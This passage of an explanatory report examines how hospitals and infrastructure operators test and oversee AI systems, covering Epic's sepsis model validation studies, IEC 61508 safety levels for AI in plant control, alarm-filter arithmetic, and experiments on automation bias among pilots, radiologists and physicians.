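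Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan IHPI that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start to when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Michigan's definition is more useful to a hospital that wants to treat patients earlier.

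A later study from the same university suggested why timing mattered so much. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses such data may partly reflect that suspicion. The researchers thought this was true of Epic's model, according to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the original model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of about 15% within a six-hour window and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas.

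The model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, as University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports. This counteracts the effect calculated above, that each alarm is more likely to be true where sepsis is more common.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals train this version on their own records, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original (cited in Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

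That study followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. In each system the researchers picked the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%, so that they could compare the other results:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of sepsis in the visits tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
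| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The new version did better at every site than the original model, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients.

The differences between sites are a strong argument for local testing. If MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had taken Michigan's sensitivity and specificity and adjusted only for its own lower frequency of sepsis, it would have expected a positive predictive value of about 6%, but the actual value was 20%. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, perhaps far fewer. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting infections patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, which would make it work better at sites where more cases begin in the emergency department.

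The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour until a full blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the definition of sepsis during that hour, before they had a count, and the researchers excluded them. The model therefore gave a usable early warning for about 42% of all septic patients at Michigan. Many of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill on arrival, but the hospital still has to plan for them without the model.

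The results also depend on whether the tester counts patients or scores. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients later developed sepsis during their stay, but only about 2% of the high scores came within four hours of its onset. The 13% is more relevant to a team that keeps a watchlist, and the 2% to a nurse who has to respond at once. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

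The hospitals could not test both versions without showing staff the alerts, because staff already depended on the old version for patient care. They let the new version raise alerts and ran the old one in the background. This may have made the new version look better than it was, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis. The frequency of sepsis did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably small. The study did not examine whether the model saved lives.

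### How many hospitals test

Michigan has unusually strong research staff. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to find out what other hospitals do. MedTech Dive reported that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had tested them for accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had tested for bias, according to *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025).

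The next year's survey showed an improvement. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give the share of hospitals using predictive AI that had tested all or most of their models:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all hospitals | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, hospitals in a larger system | 66% | 76% |
| Accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
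| Bias, all hospitals | 44% | 57% |

Accuracy testing improved at hospitals in health systems but not at independent hospitals. The gap may be partly due to the survey's wording, which covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital in a group of ten could count a test done at one of the others. The results for Epic's model show that such a test might be a poor guide to how accurate a model is for the hospital's own patients.

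The survey also relied on hospitals' own reports, and about half of the hospitals invited did not reply. Another 15% of hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. Only about 3% said they had tested none of their models. Three-quarters said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models. Sharing the responsibility can provide a second check, or it can lead each person or group to leave the work to the others.

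The survey asked about predictive AI, but many hospitals have since adopted generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, mostly to draft notes from conversations with patients. The paper does not cover local testing.

More recently, in May and June 2026, KLAS Research and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large health system in Pittsburgh, interviewed a much smaller group of 27 healthcare leaders. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports that 93% had deployed AI from outside suppliers and that 92% of those organisations evaluated it. Only 44% had a dedicated place to test it. That is about a dozen people, so even if the researchers had chosen the leaders at random,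 the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 63%.

In the interviews, leaders used "validation" to mean different things. Some meant checking that a tool fitted into the workflow, while others meant measuring accuracy, bias and safety over time. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes organisations that run formal test cases with the supplier and others that try the product in a limited pilot. A hospital could therefore truthfully say that it evaluates its AI without having measured, for example, how many septic patients its alert misses.

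### The Joint Commission's guidance

US hospitals often qualify for payment from the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid through accreditation by the Joint Commission. In June 2025 the Commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit, to spread good practice in the use of AI, and hoped to reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). The two organisations released their first guidance on 17 September 2025 (Coalition for Health AI, 2025).

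Under the guidance, hospitals should ask suppliers how they validated a product, whether it can be validated locally and how they checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. Hospitals should also name the people responsible for monitoring the product, test it regularly and voluntarily report safety events to independent organisations. They should tell patients, where appropriate, when AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant. In the Harvard Gazette, the law professor Glenn Cohen calls this a strong position because many scholars and organisations ask for less.

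In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate based on the same approach. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, says it was the first health system to earn one. The programme does not validate individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). A patient can infer from the certificate that the hospital has procedures for testing its sepsis alert, but not how well the alert performed.

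Small hospitals may be unable to afford such procedures. Cohen says people at large health systems put the cost of properly vetting one complex algorithm at $300,000 to $500,000. This estimate is second-hand and may not apply to simpler tools. At that rate, a hospital would spend $900,000 to $1.5 million to vet three algorithms before using them. Cohen thinks many hospitals could not follow the guidance if they took it seriously, and would have to decide whether to use AI at all.

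### Who should do the testing

Hospitals can reduce the cost by sharing it. Suppose a full evaluation costs $400,000, of which $300,000 pays for work that is the same at every hospital, such as examining the developer's evidence and writing the test software. Twenty hospitals working separately would spend $8 million in total. If they shared the common work, they would spend $2.3 million, or $115,000 each. Hospitals already take part in joint studies. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* covered eight Midwestern hospitals, including rural ones, and tested a model that predicts when patients will get worse.

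Assurance laboratories would test AI models for any hospital. The Biden administration wanted private laboratories, in partnership with the government, to test algorithms against agreed standards. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, described a network of these laboratories in WBUR's *This doctor says he can make AI in health care safer*. He said that hospitals often buy models without data on how the models perform for patients like their own, and that a laboratory could run the tests for hospitals that lack the means to do so themselves.

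The main objection is that the industry would be examining itself. The Coalition's members include companies that sell AI as well as hospitals that buy it, and WBUR's presenter raised the general danger of asking an industry to regulate itself. If developers pay for the tests and can choose the laboratory, a laboratory that fails half the products it tests may lose business to one that fails a tenth. Large companies could also shape the standards to suit tests they already run, making it harder for a new company with a better model to compete.

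Developers and large hospitals have much of the data and many of the specialists, so links to industry have some advantages. European device law also lets manufacturers hire the bodies that assess them, though public authorities have to approve those bodies. A network of laboratories could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning products to laboratories at random, charging developers the same fee whatever the result, and publishing every failure. It would also need to keep anyone who sells AI from choosing the test data. According to Cohen, the Trump administration has signalled that it dislikes the approach, although it agrees that there is a problem.

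A regulator has less reason to please developers and can demand information they would rather withhold. Singh called for more regulatory oversight after the Michigan study. But Robert Califf, who ran the FDA under President Biden, said the agency could not possibly hire enough people to regulate medical AI on its own. A regulator would also face the same difficulty as a laboratory. Epic's revised model needed a threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, and neither system could have learned which to use from a national test.

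A regulator or an independent laboratory is therefore the better choice for testing general claims about a model, and it should publish its findings. For a fee, it could also run the model on each hospital's past records, so that a small hospital wouldn't need to hire analysts. The hospital would still have to run the alert on its live data and find out whether its nurses respond. A hospital that cannot do this has good reason to wait, though its patients will be worse off for the delay if the alert works.

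## How infrastructure operators decide whether to rely on AI

A hospital testing a sepsis alert can expect new cases every week. A water company may run its main pumps for years without a serious failure, so it has far fewer cases to test an AI system on.

The company's pumps and valves, and the computers that control them, are operational technology, meaning hardware and software that monitor or move physical equipment. Power stations, railways and nuclear plants depend on it too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partner agencies in the US and six other countries. The document explains why AI is hard to add to these systems. Much of the equipment is old and does not produce data in a standard format. Suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary control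 products, some of which need an internet connection to work. The rare events that matter most for safety are also hard to capture in data.

Suppose the water company wants to replace its 20-year-old pump controllers, and the supplier's upgrade also includes AI that adjusts the pumps to save electricity and a filter that hides false alarms in the control room. CISA advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. A timer that runs the pumps at night, when electricity is cheap, might achieve most of the saving. CISA also advises operators to make suppliers state in the contract what AI a product contains and when the operator can switch it off. Suppliers should also report any sign that the AI can give bad advice.

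Because failures are rare, it is hard to tell whether an AI system has reduced them. CISA's guidance includes an example of a fictional plant where AI is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. If the generator normally fails four times a year, a 25% cut would mean three failures. But if nothing changed, the plant would still have three or fewer in about 43% of years by chance. The fictional assessment also lists only one risk, that staff replace parts too early, and sets no limit on how many failures the AI may miss.

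### Advice or control

The company first has to decide whether the AI will advise its staff or control the pumps itself. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, sorts AI systems by how independently they act and how much harm a failure could do. The examples in the first row are invented.

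| | People can check the output before acting on it | The AI acts with little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety | Region 1: suggests when to order spare parts | Region 2: adjusts the heating in the offices |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Region 3: helps engineers maintain a safety system | Region 4: optimises the control or protection of a plant |

In region 3, staff have time to find an error, but they have to check thoroughly because one they miss can still cause an accident. In region 4, nobody can check in time, so if the AI fails, something more robust has to contain the damage.

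The pump controller belongs in region 4 if a wrong setting could burst a water main. The company could move it to region 3 by having the AI propose the next day's pumping schedule for an engineer to approve. This would probably save less electricity, because the AI could no longer respond to changes in demand. The engineer also needs enough time to check the schedule. If she has two minutes to approve 96 settings, one for each quarter of an hour, the system is still in region 4 in practice.

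CISA recommends that infrastructure operators limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. CISA also concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in their plants.

### Protective functions

Each of the company's pumping stations has a pressure switch that cuts power to the pumps if the pressure in the main rises too high. This protective function should work whatever the AI does, so the company has to look for ways the AI could defeat it.

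The AI might be able to change the switch's setting, which the company can prevent by keeping the switch off the network. The AI and the switch might also rely on the same pressure sensor, so one faulty reading would cause errors in both. Giving the switch its own sensor would solve that.

AI can also create a less obvious danger by making a plant need its protection systems more often. The nuclear regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, and each time the reactor may have to shut down too. Suppose the reactor's protection fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If it is needed twice a year instead of once every two years, it would fail about once in 5,000 years instead of once in 20,000, even though the protection itself is unchanged. An engineer who classed the AI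 as a maintenance tool with no effect on safety would miss this risk.

The company can also use conventional equipment to limit what the AI can do, for example by keeping pump speeds between 40% and 80% of the maximum. The regulators suggest that operators can then trust the wider system instead of the AI component. But a speed of 80% may be safe when every valve is open and dangerous when a crew has closed one for repairs, so the company still needs the pressure switch.

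The regulators rely on this kind of design partly because, they wrote in 2024, no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. That is a fair description of the problem in a plant, where nobody can collect a representative sample of dangerous conditions that have hardly ever occurred. It is too strong as a general claim, because a hospital can estimate how often a sepsis alert misses patients like those in its test.

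### Why a passed test does not satisfy IEC 61508

The supplier might propose replacing the pressure switch with a trained model that recognises a dangerous surge and stops the pumps. The relevant standard is IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Nuclear plants have their own version, IEC 61513. IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). For protection that a plant rarely needs, each level corresponds to a range of failure probabilities:

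| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose the company's hazard analysis requires SIL 2. The supplier simulates 299 surges, and the model stops the pumps every time. Under the zero-failure rule, this supports the claim that the failure probability is below 1%, just inside the SIL 2 range.

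The model still does not comply with IEC 61508. Engineers use the ranges mainly for hardware that fails at random, such as a relay that sticks, but software mistakes are systematic and recur whenever the same condition does. If the model fails whenever a valve slams shut during a pump restart, and nobody simulated that, the tests will not have revealed the failure. The standard therefore also requires developers to control such mistakes through hazard analysis, specification, design, review and management of changes, and to have safety assessed by people who are sufficiently independent of the work.

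The hazard analysis matters even though, as the supplier could fairly point out, good documentation does not stop a pump. The test can cover only the conditions people thought to include, and somebody should have identified the slamming valve during the hazard analysis.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers little help with trained models. It mentions AI as a way of correcting faults and advises against using it for that at SIL 2 and above. According to the IEC's descriptions, Part 1 of the draft third edition clarifies how AI falls within the standard's scope, and Part 2 separates the SIL that a function requires from the "systematic capability" that the developer has achieved.

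The draft sorts AI software into technology classes, including class I, which existing safety methods can cover, and class II, which needs further measures. Most neural networks would probably fall outside class I. The draft applies to class II only together with a second document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 of that document, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when a comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project listing. Voting on the last part of IEC 61508 closes on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC listing.

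An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC (2024), distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using a conventional safety function to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. The water company would do better with the second arrangement, keeping the pressure switch, whose failures engineers understand, and letting the AI save electricity within the limits the switch enforces. The supplier then does not have to prove that the model detects every dangerous surge.

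### When the AI is wrong or unavailable

For each AI function, the company has to decide what the plant will do without it. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to staff, much as the landing aid's monitor switches control to a simpler autopilot.

Operators need to choose the fallback carefully. Suppose the pump AI runs on the supplier's servers and the connection fails at three in the morning. If the pumps keep their last setting, they will stay at their low night-time speed. By seven o'clock the town is using 500 cubic metres an hour more than the pumps deliver, and a reservoir holding 2,000 cubic metres will be empty by eleven. A fixed daily schedule stored at the pumping station would be less efficient than the AI but would keep the water flowing.

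A lost connection is easy to detect, but a plausible wrong output is harder because the company needs another measurement to compare it with. For the pumps, this could be the reservoir level. If the AI predicts that the level will rise overnight but it falls for two hours, the controllers can switch to the fixed schedule and alert the staff.

### Whether staff can still run the plant

How well manual control works as a fallback depends on the people who have to take over. The nuclear regulators note that reactor operators can memorise the logic of their conventional circuits and readily tell when one is malfunctioning, for instance by comparing it with other instruments. Operators cannot learn a neural network this way. They may second-guess its decisions, or automation bias may make them a poor backup.

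Skills also disappear as people leave. If the water company has 20 control-room workers and replaces four each year, after three years 12 may never have set the pumps by hand. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration sensors and their own senses, and to know what to do when an output is wrong.

The company could turn the AI off for one day a month and have the staff run the pumps. It would lose about 3% of its electricity saving. If the staff could not manage on a quiet day in April, the company would know that it had no working manual fallback, even if its procedures included one.

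### An alarm filter

The alarm filter, the other half of the supplier's offer, looks less dangerous because it doesn't control anything. Suppose the control room gets 1,000 alarms a day, ten of them genuine, and the filter hides 95% of the false alarms and 0.5% of the genuine ones.

| | Genuine | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms each day | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Hidden by the filter | 0.05 | 940.5 | About 941 |
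| Seen by staff | 9.95 | 49.5 | About 59 |

With the filter, staff now see an alarm every 24 minutes instead of every minute and a half, and one in six is genuine instead of one in 100. But the filter also hides one genuine alarm every 20 days, or about 18 a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends first on how many genuine alarms the staff were already missing. If they overlooked 2% of the genuine alarms when there were 1,000 alarms to check, they missed one every five days. If they overlook only 0.5% when there are 59 to check, the staff and the filter together miss one every ten days, which is half as many. A company can make this comparison only if it has measured how many genuine alarms its staff missed without the filter.

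It also matters which alarms the filter hides. Suppose one genuine alarm in 1,000, or three or four a year, warns of something that could badly hurt people. All of these could be among the 18 that the filter hides, and its supplier could still truthfully report that it hides only 0.5% of genuine alarms. To show by testing that the filter hides fewer than 1% of these serious alarms, the company would need to test it on 299 of them without it hiding any, and collecting that many would take about 80 years.

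The company should therefore exempt alarms linked to its protective functions from filtering. It can also simulate rare faults, but only those that engineers have thought of. The filter should store the alarms it hides so that staff can check them for mistakes. Checking a random 50 of them each day would find a genuine alarm only about once a year. Staff would find mistakes faster by checking, each time they discover an equipment fault, whether the filter had hidden a warning of it.

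### Published results

The best-known results for AI control of industrial equipment come from cooling. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Google's AI company DeepMind described a system that adjusted the cooling of Google's data centres every five minutes. An earlier version had only made recommendations. The local control system checked each action before executing it, and staff could return to conventional rules at any time. DeepMind reported that energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over the first months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two other facilities.

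These results are several years old and come from the companies that developed the technology. They show that AI can usefully control physical equipment when conventional controls limit what it does. But they are much better evidence of energy savings than of safety. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so its owner can measure the savings within weeks, whereas a dangerous error that occurs once in ten years would probably not appear in the results. Overheated computers also threaten the public less than a burst main or a train on the wrong track.

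There is little public evidence on how reliably AI performs in power, water and rail systems or in nuclear plants. The nuclear regulators wrote in 2024 that there was limited experience with AI in nuclear safety and security. Operators have good reason to withhold plant diagrams and process data, which can help an attacker. But a water company could publish how many genuine alarms its alarm filter hid last year without revealing where its valves are. Pooling such figures across companies is the only quick way to learn about failures that each company sees once in a decade.

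### What official guidance adds

The US Department of Homeland Security published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure on 14 November 2024, according to Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). It gives responsibilities to AI developers, infrastructure operators, cloud providers, public bodies and civil society. Morrison Foerster reports that developers should test for failure modes and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks. Operators should secure their AI systems and tell the public how they use AI to provide services. The framework is voluntary, unlike the duties the AI Act will impose on operators in Europe.

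The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing more detailed guidance for infrastructure operators. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced the work on 7 April 2026 and asked operators how they use AI and where they find existing guidance confusing. The planned document would help operators tell developers what they need in terms that developers can act on. It would supplement NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, which NIST is revising (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework* page). NIST also invited comments until 6 October 2026 on a draft framework for evaluating AI systems (NIST, *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page).

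Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the needs of critical infrastructure. A system degrades gracefully if it loses performance gradually instead of stopping without warning. The water company could test for this by disconnecting sensors one at a time and watching the pumps. Deterministic behaviour, where the same inputs always produce the same output, makes faults easier to reproduce and investigate. It is weaker evidence of safety, because a deterministic alarm filter can hide the same serious alarm every time.

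## What users can check while the system is running

A hospital or water company can spend months testing an AI system before relying on it. The person who then acts on a single output may have minutes or seconds, and can check it only against whatever other evidence is at hand. For the systems discussed so far, that might be:

| User and output | Time available | Evidence to compare it with | What the user cannot find out in time |
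|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, sepsis alert | 15 minutes | How the patient looks and what has happened on the ward today | Whether sepsis will develop tonight |
| Radiologist, software's marks on a mammogram | About half a minute | The image itself | Whether a biopsy would find cancer |
| Pilot, landing aid at a height of 60 metres | About 16 seconds before touchdown | The runway ahead and the other instruments | Why the system chose this path |
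| Control-room worker, new pump setting | Minutes to hours | The reservoir level | Whether the forecast of tomorrow's demand is right |

The nurse can check an alarm fairly well because she has evidence that the alert lacks. In the invented table for 1,000 patients, 40 of the 135 alarms were true. Suppose that 30% of the flagged patients with sepsis have mottled skin, compared with 5% of the flagged patients without sepsis. If she sees mottled skin, the chance that the alarm is true rises from 30% to about 72%. If she doesn't, it falls only to about 24%, so this check is much better for confirming an alarm than for dismissing one.

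She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the alert sounded because of a fast pulse, that pulse gives her no further reason to believe the alert. Mishra suggests treating a model's output like a colleague's disagreement, as evidence about how far a doctor should trust her own diagnosis. But she can ask a colleague which signs he relied on, and she can't ask the model.

Nothing prompts her to check the patients without an alert. Ten of these 865 patients also have sepsis, and she will find them only through her ordinary rounds.

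### What Article 14 expects

The EU AI Act relies on users to catch some of a high-risk system's errors. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must enable users to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. These abilities only have to be "appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't specify how much time the overseer needs or what share of errors she should catch. A developer could supply a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and argue that it had complied. But the article also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", so that argument would be weak if the developer's own tests showed that users missed most errors.

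### When review reduces errors

Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases. A reviewer checks every output, catches 60% of the errors, and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct outputs. For 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | Errors she misses | Errors she introduces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Reviewer catches 40% | 30 | 19 | 49 |

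One reviewer lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.9%, and the other lowers it only to 4.9%. If each check takes three minutes, the better reviewer spends 50 hours to prevent 11 errors.

If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of correct outputs that she overturns, then

joint error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review reduces errors only if *ce* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. In this example, she has to catch more than 38% of the errors. If the model were wrong in only 1% of cases, her review would add errors overall even if she caught every mistake, because in 1,000 cases she would correct ten errors and introduce about 20. A reviewer who was useful when the hospital bought the system may therefore do harm after an upgrade makes the system more accurate.

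This arithmetic treats all errors as equally serious. If she corrects missed cancers and her own mistakes only send healthy women for another scan, review may be worthwhile even if the total number of errors rises. The hospital still needs to know both of her rates, and it has probably never measured them.

### Experiments in the cockpit

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a well-known experiment in 1999, in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when to respond to events. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew the aid could make mistakes and their gauges were always right.

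Students using an aid that announced events missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. Overestimating its reliability doesn't explain this, since on average they put it at about 82% when it was 94%.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would stop helping overall once it failed on about a fifth of events.

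Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the aircraft's alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

### Experiments with radiologists

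In 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, report that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists had to put each mammogram in a standard category of suspicion. They chose the correct category this often:

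| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The percentages probably overstate the danger in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers simulated the AI. They also compared good suggestions with bad ones, so part of the difference may come from the good ones helping.

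In a newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often.

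On 14 healthy cases where the software raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without it to 39% with it. They could evidently dismiss some of its marks. The researchers therefore want developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But more marks take longer to check. The median reading time was 25 seconds for a case with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more.

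The study was small, and the researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong in nearly half of them. The MASAI trial found higher sensitivity with AI in ordinary screening, so gains on other cancers can outweigh these losses. But a radiologist who catches fewer of the software's misses than she would have caught alone is a weaker safeguard than her record without the software suggests.

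### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

Language models can give confidently worded advice on almost any case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

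Physicians offered sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, scores on them fell by about twice as much. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

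The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better alone. Both groups had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that it did not fully protect them. Models newer than ChatGPT-4o may make fewer errors, but doctors would not necessarily be better at noticing the errors that remain.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, and those with ordinary resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with ordinary resources. Advising doctors to be more sceptical might therefore lead them to follow less bad advice but also to ignore more good advice.

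Doctors may be less inclined to copy a model in real consultations than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers could not reliably tell the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how often the doctors noticed the chatbot's errors.

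### Explanations

A user who could see why a system produced an output might recognise a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to work out why patients in written cases had severe breathing problems. Some clinicians saw a model's prediction, and some also saw a chest X-ray that highlighted the areas influencing the prediction. The researchers biased some of the models to rely on features such as age or body weight.

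| | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

For the biased models, the highlighting fell on parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease, which should have warned the clinicians. Yet showing them the highlighting recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, and even that could be due to chance. The clinicians were answering an online survey and had little practice with highlighted X-rays, so they might do better with experience.

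Other studies give little reason to expect a large improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Written reasoning may not solve the problem either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that biased answers greatly reduced the benefit of AI to physicians diagnosing rare blood disorders, and that having the model reason step by step did not restore it.

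*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. An explanation is therefore most likely to help if it makes the output easier to check, as the kidney result and guideline did for the pharmacist. A coloured patch on an X-ray helps less because it only shows a doctor where to look.

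### Losing the skill to check

A user who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at the task she is supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied this possibility at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

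In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

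The study was observational, however, so other changes may have affected the results. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. Loss of skill could explain part of that, but the patients may also have been healthier. The doctors may also have been more hurried, as the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI.

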